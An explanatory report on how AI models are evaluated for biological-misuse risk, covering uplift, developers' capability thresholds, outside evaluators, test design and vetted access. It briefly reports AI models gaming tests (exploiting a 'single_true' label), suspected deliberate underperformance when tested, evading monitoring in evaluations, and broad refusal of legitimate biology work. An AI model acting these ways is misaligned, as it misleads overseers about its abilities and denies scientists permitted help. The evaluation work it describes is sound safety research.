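# Testing AI models for biological misuse: how it is done and how it differs from cybersecurity testing

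## What biological misuse testing measures

Biological misuse testing checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause harm with biology, for instance by making or spreading a dangerous pathogen. AI developers test their own models before release, and specialist evaluators and government institutes run further tests. The methods range from multiple-choice questions to trials in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help. Under developers' published safety policies, a model that tests at a given level of biological ability needs stronger safeguards, and the least restricted version may go only to vetted organisations.

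Much of the concern is about synthetic biology, the design and assembly of genetic material. Since the early 2000s, scientists have been able to order custom DNA sequences from commercial suppliers for vaccine development and other ordinary research. In 2017, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, researchers built a complete virus from made-to-order DNA that cost about $100,000. The virus was harmless to people, but the worry was that the same approach might work for a harmful one.

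Research like this is dual-use, meaning it can serve good or bad ends, and a question about it often gives no clue which the asker intends. For this reason, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set Fable 5 to block almost all biology questions at launch, as it explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has about 40% fewer biology blocks than the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), but it still blocks most biology research tasks. Most people who run into these blocks are presumably biologists doing their jobs.

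Two kinds of AI model are relevant to biological misuse. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use ordinary language to discuss almost any subject, and can explain a method, plan a project or suggest why an experiment failed. Biological design tools are specialised models that predict or generate biological sequences or structures. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Design tools have been hard to use without expertise, because a user needs to know what to enter and how to interpret the output. A reporter for the publication Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and could make little of the results.

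Language models are lowering that barrier. An AI agent (a language model that can operate software by itself) can run the specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. More recently, language models have begun to do some of the design work themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that the company's latest general models matched or beat specialised ones on most of the computational protein tasks it tried, using only reasoning and ordinary code. Predicting a complete protein structure remained a weak point, and specialised models still helped to supply sequences and pick candidates for the laboratory tests. The distinction between language models and design tools is blurring, but it still matters in practice because the most widely used language models run behind a company's safeguards, while most design tools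 are open-source and have none.

### Uplift

A model that answers a hard biology question correctly has shown that it holds some knowledge. Whether this changes what anyone can do is a separate matter, since the same answer may be one web search away. The field's word for the change is uplift: the improvement in what a person can do with an AI model over what they can do without it, usually with the internet alone. It is a difference between two conditions. With invented numbers:

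- Internet alone: 20 of 100 people complete the task.
- Internet and an AI model: 35 of 100 complete it, so the uplift is 35% − 20% = 15 percentage points.

If 34 people in the first group had finished instead of 20, the second group's result would be the same, but the uplift would be only one point. Uplift depends on both groups' results, which is why the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes controlled studies as a comparison between people who use AI and people who use other resources, such as internet search. How the difference is stated also matters. A rise from 1 person in 100 to 3 in 100 is only two points, but it triples the number who succeed, and the tripling is more alarming when success means a working weapon.

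Measured uplift also depends on which tools the model is compared with. OpenAI's safety policy uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Against that fixed baseline, a new model can provide a lot of uplift even if it adds nothing to what last year's models offered. A tester who gives the comparison group today's internet, where AI answers appear at the top of search results, will measure less uplift. Both baselines are valid, but only the second measures what the model adds to what people can already find online.

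Uplift also depends on who receives it. Novice uplift is help to someone with little biological training, and the usual fear is that it would let such a person make a known threat. In TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, from May 2025, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, described the risk that a novice terrorist "like Timothy McVeigh", who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, could acquire a far more destructive weapon than he could otherwise have made. Expert uplift is help to someone already skilled, and the fear is that it would lead to a new threat, which existing defences might not cover.

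Helping a novice and helping an expert call for different tests. A novice lacks basic competence, including tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that textbooks leave out. A patient explanation of standard methods might help a novice a great deal but not a working virologist, who is short of time, colleagues in neighbouring specialties, and ideas that hold up in experiments. A model could be very good at helping novices and poor at helping experts, so the developers' policies treat the two as separate levels.

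### The developers' thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in a developer's safety policy, at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond the 2021 baseline, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A "novice" here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment, with no person involved. Both levels require safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development.

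Anthropic calls its two levels CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards), Anthropic described CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. CB-2 is the ability to functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. The wording of CB-2 has changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the company's policy changes, so a CB-2 judgement from early 2026 may not refer to quite the same threshold as one from the autumn.

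Google DeepMind's equivalent is a "critical capability level" called CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uplift 1. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches this level if, in reference scenarios, it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind classifies attackers by their resources, while OpenAI and Anthropic classify them by their skill. The two scales can't be converted exactly, because a skilled biologist with no money would rank high on skill but low on resources.

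The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 17 November 2026) classifies the company's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, as High in biology and chemistry. The card has separate sets of evaluations for the High and Critical levels. OpenAI classes both models as Critical in cybersecurity but has not declared any model Critical in biology. It seems to expect that one eventually will be. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, quotes a passage in which the company says it is "beginning to prepare" for crossing the biological threshold and is developing four representative scenarios to guide its safeguards.

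Anthropic has classified its models as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2 throughout the second half of 2026, though it has not sounded certain that they fall short of CB-2. In June, it called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It reached the same classification for Claude Opus 5 in July, for Mythos 5.1 in September ("with some uncertainty"), and for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. Anthropic again decided against CB-2 for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have led to a different one.

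A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, made a similar complaint about OpenAI's policy, objecting that the High threshold leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. In terms of the example above, the policies define uplift as a difference but don't specify how large it must be, beyond calling it "meaningful". The upper levels are no more precise. An outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, *Review of the CB risk determination*, took the question to be whether models can substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. Acceleration is a much lower bar, and a model could meet it years before it could replace an expert.

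A classification also does not establish that the danger is real. When OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology, in July 2025, it stated in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence of the capability and was acting as a precaution. The High classification is best read as meaning that OpenAI was no longer willing to assume the product lacked the capability.

### Four things a test can examine

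Reports of a model's biological abilities often combine results that concern different things. In *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a working group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States distinguishes four things that can be evaluated: an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and the performance of a person with access to AI. The biosecurity programme of NTI, a non-profit security organisation, convenes the group with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing.

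The underlying model is the trained network itself. Testers who want to know the most it could do try to examine it without safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that many biosafety evaluations take place after a model's final training but before the developer adds mitigations. In practice, people use a configured system, which combines the model with instructions, settings, software tools and safeguards. Configuration alone can change a score. For example, NTI notes that setting a model's reasoning effort, which controls how long it works on a problem, to "high" or "max" may produce different results, and that evaluators do not always report which setting they used.

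Safeguard tests measure whether a model's controls stop harmful help from getting out. A refusal in such a test does not show whether the underlying model could have answered. The non-profit evaluator SecureBio had an unusually good chance to compare safeguards in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI gave it several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. One variant had no biological safeguards. Another had no classifiers (separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) but kept whatever caution OpenAI had trained into the model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of that second variant rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening, while every variant with full production safeguards refused them all. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an update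 that refused every request on the test. That improvement could have happened without any change in the model's knowledge of biology.

Anthropic's November release illustrates the same point from the customer's side. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Fable, the version on general sale, has stricter safeguards. A test of the underlying model therefore gives one result for both, while a safeguard test gives a separate result for each. Help Net Security reports that when Fable blocks a biology request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 5, and returns that model's answer, so a careless tester scoring Fable's replies to biology questions might be grading Opus instead.

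The fourth object is a person. An uplift study, in the strict sense, compares how people perform with and without AI. Its result is specific to the participants, tasks and resources in that study, and NTI adds that the study needs enough participants to detect an effect of practical size. If ten students with a chatbot do no better than ten without one, the chatbot may be useless, or the study may be too small to show that it helps. A high score for the model on its own doesn't show that it helps people either, since they may fail to ask for information the model could provide, or fail to carry out its instructions.

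### From capability to risk

The working group states, "None of these evaluations directly measure biological risk." To draw a conclusion about risk from a test result, an evaluator needs a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, where they would have access to the AI and what steps they would take to cause harm. The evaluator then needs evidence that the capability removes or weakens a bottleneck on that path, or makes the resulting harm worse. NTI points out that a better score on a knowledge test may mean very little if the attacker's real difficulty is getting materials, hands-on expertise or laboratory space. Evidence that a model can troubleshoot failed work matters more, provided that such failures would otherwise have stopped the attacker.

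Most biological evaluations deal with designing and producing a pathogen. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood, so a model could in principle matter most at a step that few tests cover. The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway shows how important a single step can be, though it used sarin, a nerve agent, rather than a pathogen. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had the will, money and chemical knowledge to make sarin, and it killed 14 people. According to Transformer, it might have killed hundreds or more if it had not bungled the release.

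The working group's list does not include intent, which may be the largest factor. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. This record is reassuring if it is read as evidence that skill alone does not make someone an attacker. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if the people who want to carry out attacks have mostly lacked the skill, a tool that supplies it removes the protection everyone had. The record fits both readings because it comes almost entirely from before such a tool existed.

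The risk a model poses also depends on outside defences. For example, DNA suppliers can check orders against databases of dangerous sequences and flag suspicious ones. If more suppliers did this well, a model with the same test scores would pose less risk.

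## Who runs the tests and how a round of testing proceeds

The company that builds a model runs the first biological tests on it and decides how to classify the result. Outside organisations write some of the tests, run others and advise governments on what the scores mean. Several of these organisations pay one another, which affects how independent the outside results are.

### The organisations and their contracts

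Developers' internal teams choose, run and mark the tests and write the system card, but they get much of their test material from outside the company. To test GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI used virology questions from SecureBio, multiple-choice questions it had built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and a test of viral design from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. Academic researchers and Velocity Bio, which generates data for drug discovery, supplied unpublished experimental results.

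SecureBio is the most prominent of the outside evaluators. Its tests appear in model cards or risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to two of its directors, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*. They name five sources of income, without giving amounts:

- Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, made a multi-year grant.
- The Frontier Model Forum (which they call the "Foundation Model Forum") made several grants, including for research on AI agents and on operational security.
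- Several AI developers pay to license SecureBio's tests.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, gave it a contract for biological research and development.
- The EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under European law, has a contract for biological evaluations in which SecureBio takes part.

Developers therefore fund SecureBio directly, through licences, and indirectly, through the Forum, their own industry body. SecureBio has also given developers training datasets and lists of dangerous topics to filter out of training data, so it helps to make some of the models it later tests. These ties could make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass its customers. SecureBio has nonetheless published unflattering results. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, it found that the model, OpenAI's previous flagship, refused only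 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

Other evaluators have narrower roles. Sequitur Research ran its own biological evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI included in the system card. Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, worked with OpenAI on a laboratory evaluation in which GPT-5 tried to make a standard molecular biology procedure more efficient over several rounds of experiments. This evaluation tested scientific usefulness rather than misuse, but a model that can improve a harmless procedure may have some of the skills that worry biosecurity experts. According to an unofficial web page titled *SecureBio*, the consultancy Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science developed long virology tasks with SecureBio for Anthropic's models.

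Governments also have their own testers. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI named CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute as partners, and said it had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on AI's role in wet labs. CAISI can also get help from other parts of the US government. In November 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it set up a taskforce on national-security testing with the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments.

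Public documents make it hard to tell how much biology testing the government institutes do. In the capability chapters of the Astra card, the UK institute's results concern whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, and the only outside biology results come from SecureBio. The institutes may have done more in private. Several developers share many details of their evaluations with the institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of published model reports.

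The US government can also influence a release without publishing a test result. Before launching GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI showed officials what the models could do. OpenAI then limited the first release to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, as the company explained in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

The developer usually sets the scope of a third-party test, because it decides which versions of the model to hand over, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. Within those limits, the evaluator may be free to choose its methods. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of the method. The developer owns the results of its own tests and chooses what to publish, while ownership of results from outside tests depends on the agreement. SecureBio's published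 principles allow some redactions, such as protected intellectual property, but don't let developers hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps a set of questions that it shares with nobody, to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the questions it has shared.

### A round of testing: GPT-6 Astra

A round begins with a threat model. For the High level, which concerns novices and known threats, OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory work is one of the main bottlenecks, especially tacit knowledge and working out why an experiment failed. For the Critical level, which concerns experts and new threats, it expects the bottlenecks to include creative ideas and designing a novel pathogen. OpenAI gives priority to biology over chemistry because a biological attack could be more severe, and it rates "biological and chemical" capability mainly on the biology results.

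The threat model guides the choice of tests. For the High level, OpenAI ran four written tests of laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. For the Critical level, it kept one older test of biological design, added three new ones and retired two. In one of the retired tests, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one was right. OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had inferred this from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". The other retired test graded the model's DNA designs against another AI system's predictions, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to reproduce that system's mistakes.

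Next, the testers need a version of the model that will answer. OpenAI trains its models to refuse many requests in the areas the Critical tests cover, so it also ran most of those tests on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks that training. On the High tests, it used a version that could refuse and calculated a second score that counted refusals as correct. SecureBio received an ordinary pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards, and OpenAI switched off its production classifiers for the capability tests.

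Outside testers get little time with a model. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5, an earlier model, from 2 to 9 April 2026. Eight days is enough to run a set of computer-based tests several times, but not to run a trial in which volunteers learn laboratory work over weeks. This may be one reason why OpenAI cited "previous" wet-lab uplift studies when classifying Astra and left open the possibility that later studies would change the classification.

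The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get the model to perform as well as it can. OpenAI tried several kinds of prompting and supporting software, but it describes its results as a lower bound, since someone else might get more out of the model with further training, longer runs or better tools. A model may also underperform on purpose. In *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that when its testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could do this in evaluations without being caught. The finding does not show that Astra did so in the biology tests.

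The results for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, gave more cause for suspicion. Its scores on OpenAI's High-level biology tests fell slightly, while its Critical-level scores rose slightly. Sequitur found large improvements, SecureBio's results were mixed, and two outside experts judged the model weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks the best explanation is that the model detected it was being tested and did worse as a result. He may be right, but the results could also differ because the evaluators measured different skills, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

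To interpret the scores, OpenAI compares them with indicative thresholds. For three of the High tests, it asked scientists with relevant expertise to take the test, or used an evaluator's existing results, and set the threshold at about the score that separates the top fifth from the rest. For the tacit-knowledge test, it used the score that experts would get if each question went to their most common answer. The Critical thresholds have less behind them. OpenAI called its approach to them preliminary, and for the three new tests it relied mainly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. These were Astra's results:

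| Level | Task | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Threshold passed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Troubleshoot virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) | Yes |
| High | Correct errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) | No |
| High | Answer questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) | Only with refusals counted as correct |
| High | Correct errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) | Yes |
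| Critical | Predict which variants of a gene-therapy virus will assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 | No |
| Critical | Predict how small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | No |
| Critical | Rank how well certain viruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | No |
| Critical | Predict mutations in a virus that infects bacteria | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 | No |

The figures in brackets count refusals as correct. The Critical rows use different scales, so their scores can't be compared with each other. Where OpenAI tested two versions of Astra, the table gives the better result.

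OpenAI reports that Astra passed three of the four thresholds in the High tests, or two without the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge test and the test on unpublished protocols may be saturated, and it is considering retiring both. That would leave one test that Astra passed comfortably and one that it failed even after the adjustment. The case for High looks weaker with only those two tests, although saturation isn't evidence that a model lacks an ability. A saturated test can no longer measure how much the newest model has improved on the last one.

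Based on these results, OpenAI classified Astra as High but not Critical. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review such classifications and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies are part of the OpenAI organisation.

A High classification requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before release. These safeguards also need testing, some of which happens late. SecureBio measured the 66% refusal rate for GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had released the model to its first, limited group of users. The same safeguards let through 99% of the harmless prompts, so OpenAI seems to have tuned them to avoid frustrating legitimate users, even though they miss some dangerous requests as a result.

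The round ends when the developer publishes the system card, though the numbers may still change. On 30 October, OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's results in the Astra card, lowering the score on a test of specialist biological knowledge from 61.6% to 59.2%. According to Infobae, the original figure came from a run with web search switched on, while the comparison models were tested without it. The error was small and didn't affect the classification, but it was as large as many of the differences between successive models.

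### Treating a model as dangerous as a precaution

OpenAI concluded from the test results that it should treat Astra "precautionarily" as High, without claiming to have shown that the model can help a novice make a weapon. The company had explained its reasoning in June 2025, when it wrote that it would not be acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happened before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. The proof that a model can help someone make a pandemic pathogen might be a pandemic itself, so waiting for proof makes less sense here than it does when a mistake is easy to correct.

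The argument weighs the expected harm that safeguards prevent against the burden they impose. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the burden of the safeguards, which falls mostly on scientists whose legitimate questions go unanswered. Safeguards are worthwhile if *p* × *H* > *C*. If *p* is only 5%, they're worthwhile whenever *H* is more than 20 times *C*. That condition isn't demanding for an attack that might kill thousands of people or more, even if the estimate of *p* is very rough.

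OpenAI first used this approach for ChatGPT agent. NTI supported it in *Risky Business*, calling the High classification the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need. OpenAI has since extended the approach to cheaper models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three versions of the model as High in biology and chemistry, including the low-cost Luna.

The weakness of the argument is that it has no stopping point. Nobody can rule out that a model would help some novice somewhere, so a developer that took "we can't rule it out" literally would have to restrict nearly everything. The indicative thresholds prevent this by specifying how much evidence should trigger the precaution, but they also make the decision sensitive to numbers that are partly a matter of judgement. *H* counts only the harm that the safeguards would prevent, so unreliable safeguards weaken the case for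 having them, or strengthen the case for better ones.

OpenAI is less cautious about the Critical level, reasoning that it does not need to treat Astra as Critical because the model passed none of the four thresholds. Under a strict precautionary argument, the tests would have to rule the capability out. It is doubtful that they do, since OpenAI regards its scores as lower bounds and its thresholds as provisional. However, OpenAI's conclusion is supported by the fact that at least some of the tests are easier than the real task, and a model that does badly on the easier problem will probably do badly on the harder one. In the human-protein test, for example, the model receives about half of the experimental results and has to predict the rest, which is much more constrained than designing something new. Three of Astra's four results were also far from their thresholds. Astra came closer on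 the gene-therapy virus test, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, but this was no improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529.

### Vetted access

A developer that treats a model as dangerous has to decide how to serve biologists who would use it for legitimate work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved towards giving the public a restricted version and approved organisations a more permissive one.

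SecureBio built the same distinction into BioTIER, the test on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66%. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a model should refuse 249 of the prompts whoever is asking. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which a model should refuse to discuss with the public but may discuss with verified researchers. Vetted access is mainly about this group. The remaining 144 are harmless, and a model should always answer them.

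OpenAI's product for these users is GPT-Rosalind. The June 2026 version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, was GPT-5.5 with additional training, according to its system card. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released on 30 October, has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra, with no new training data or tuning. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it.

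The effect shows up on the tacit-knowledge test, where Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. Rosalind-6 scored 15 points higher even though both models use the same underlying network. It still refuses requests to make biological weapons, and OpenAI classifies both models as High.

An organisation that wants to use Rosalind-6 must show OpenAI that it has a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use for the model, and proper governance and control over who can log in. Non-governmental applicants also go through company verification and compliance checks. Government bodies have a separate route, limited to approved uses in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. Customers must have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs an experiment or a publication. These requirements keep out anonymous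 users but protect less against a trusted employee who turns malicious.

Anthropic restricts biology on Fable, its public model, by passing blocked requests to a less capable one. When Fable 5 launched, this applied to almost all biology requests. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced an update that had cut these "fallbacks" by about 85% in its testing, so that people could ask Fable about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to Claude Opus 5. An October version of the company's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, still advised against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology or drug development. Fable 5.2 still turns away most research tasks.

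Anthropic gave two reasons for starting with such a broad block. Its assessments indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor, and such people can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. It also said that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, not just biologists.

Anthropic has been working with the US government to give those biologists access to its more capable Mythos models. It had enrolled the first participants by August, according to *Expanding support for scientists*. In September, it said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work.

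### Who should control the testing

SecureBio depends on developers for access to their models, but it also criticizes how they grant it. In *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, it objects that access varies between developers, that companies often set the scope of testing themselves, and that nothing requires them to act on what evaluators find. A developer could therefore offer a heavily safeguarded model for a few days, exclude the most worrying tasks and still call the result independent testing.

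SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological evaluations for any model the government buys or deploys. It also wants developers to have some protection from legal liability if they submit to testing and fix the problems found, and it wants standard tests so that scores can be compared across models. SecureBio sells evaluations and would probably benefit from such a requirement, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but the complaints about access and scope accurately describe the present system.

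SecureBio cites Anthropic's experience in the summer of 2026 as an example of what can happen without established procedures. Anthropic had chosen to give selected companies and agencies early access to its Mythos model so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before others found them. When Fable went on general sale two months later, officials worried that users might get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the model worldwide until the department lifted its restrictions. The concern then was cyberattacks, but SecureBio fears a similar scramble over biology, where dangerous capabilities are harder to define.

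Developers defend the present arrangement by arguing that they can test a model throughout its development and respond quickly. OpenAI says that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It has also paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Those decisions followed problems with controlling AI agents, not with biology, but they are evidence that a company will sometimes delay a product even when no law requires it. Voluntary outside testing has also led OpenAI to fix the screening-evasion problem that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

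The developer could also have left the problem alone, and it can revise its own risk classifications. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025, because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. Employees had kept finding problematic answers after the model's release, and executives had reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers. OpenAI may have had good evidence for the lower rating, but under the present arrangement it didn't have to show that evidence to anyone outside the company.

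## Written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting

All four tests that support OpenAI's High classification of GPT-6 Astra are written tests. The model answers questions about biology and laboratory work, and a program compares its answers with a key or a marking scheme. These question sets are popular because they are cheap to rerun and give a score that testers can compare between companies and over time. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review by the research organisation Epoch AI of eight developers' tests, found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

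### How testers build a question set

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, is the main example. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, many of which include an image. A question describes a laboratory situation, supplies the necessary information and asks which factors matter or need changing. SecureBio begins a test by choosing one specific capability to measure, according to Cai's talk on its methods, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025).

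According to Ho and Berg, SecureBio wanted questions that were useful in practice, often depended on tacit knowledge, and had answers that nobody could find on the internet. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Reviewing these questions is harder than checking a fact in a textbook, because the reviewer has to make sure that the answer is right, that it doesn't just reflect one laboratory's habits, and that the wording doesn't give it away.

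SecureBio doesn't post the questions publicly because a model might learn the answers during training. It also gave the test to virologists so it could compare their scores with the models'. The virologists, who could use the internet and received questions from their own sub-fields, scored 22.1% on average.

Strict marking helps explain why specialists score so low. The test-taker must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. A question with five statements, for example, has 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary four-option question. If an expert judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, and the five judgements are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. An expert with the average score may therefore judge about three in four statements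 correctly. On the same assumptions, a score of 61% would require judging about 91% of statements correctly.

SecureBio also uses open-answer questions, which a marker grades against a rubric (a list of points that a good answer should contain). These are harder to answer by guessing and closer to what a person would ask a model. But the rubric's author has to decide what deserves a mark, and a model can lose marks for a sensible answer that the author didn't think of.

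The figures for the VCT vary slightly between documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, lists 279 questions in the full test. It leaves out the 172 that need images and gives an expert average of 21.1% on the other 107. SecureBio's current chart gives an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio may have dropped some questions since it first published the test, which would explain both the lower count and the small change in the baseline. A score on the text-only questions isn't directly comparable with a score on the full set.

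### Results on the Virology Capabilities Test

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, already matched the median virologist on questions in their own narrow area, according to Cai. Newer models score far higher. SecureBio measured GPT-5.6 Sol at about 54% without Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. In December, SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about 61% in the autumn of 2026, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, and that Claude Opus 5.5 was at a similar level.

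The three-point gain between the two Astra models is too small to mean much. SecureBio runs the test at least ten times on each model, which averages out chance differences between runs but doesn't add questions. With 322 questions, the standard error of a 61% score is about √(0.61 × 0.39 / 322), or 2.7 percentage points, so a different selection of questions could easily have moved the score by three points. Both models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than this calculation implies. The gap of nearly 40 points between the best models and the specialists is much too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

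Some of the gap might come from test-taking skill, since a model can sometimes pick the right option from its wording without understanding the problem. SecureBio has written a second version, VCT-v2, that is more resistant to such shortcuts, and found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that one too. If shortcuts had produced much of the original result, the score on the new version would probably have been lower.

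GPT-6.2 Astra had more mixed results on SecureBio's other written tests. It scored modestly higher than its predecessor on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. It scored lower than its predecessor on a test of molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, a test of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio concluded that the model was not a distinct step up in biological ability.

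The VCT is also easier for a model than helping someone in a real laboratory would be. Cai called the test "pretty limited" because it consists of single questions with single answers, while a person with a failing experiment would go back and forth with the model. Each question also includes the information needed to answer it, whereas a novice might not know which details to mention. Measuring how much this matters requires trials with novices.

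### Earlier designs: WMDP and LAB-Bench

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is one of two older question sets that appear often in developers' reports. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. It was meant partly to help researchers develop "unlearning", a way of removing hazardous knowledge from a model. Factual questions suit that purpose, but Ho and Berg thought many of the benchmark's questions resembled a science quiz and had little to do with practical work.

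LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant. One part covers figures in papers and another covers biological sequences. A third, ProtocolQA, tests whether the model can find errors that were added to published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubted that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make. They also pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol, since it is public.

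OpenAI still uses ProtocolQA, but in an open-ended form that makes the model write its own answer, and this change seems to matter a lot. Ho and Berg considered LAB-Bench largely saturated by June 2025, meaning that models scored too high on it to be told apart. More than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.4% on OpenAI's open-ended version, well below the 54% threshold. Recognising an error in a list of options is easier than finding one unprompted, and only the ability to find errors unprompted would help someone who didn't already know the options.

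### How to count a refusal

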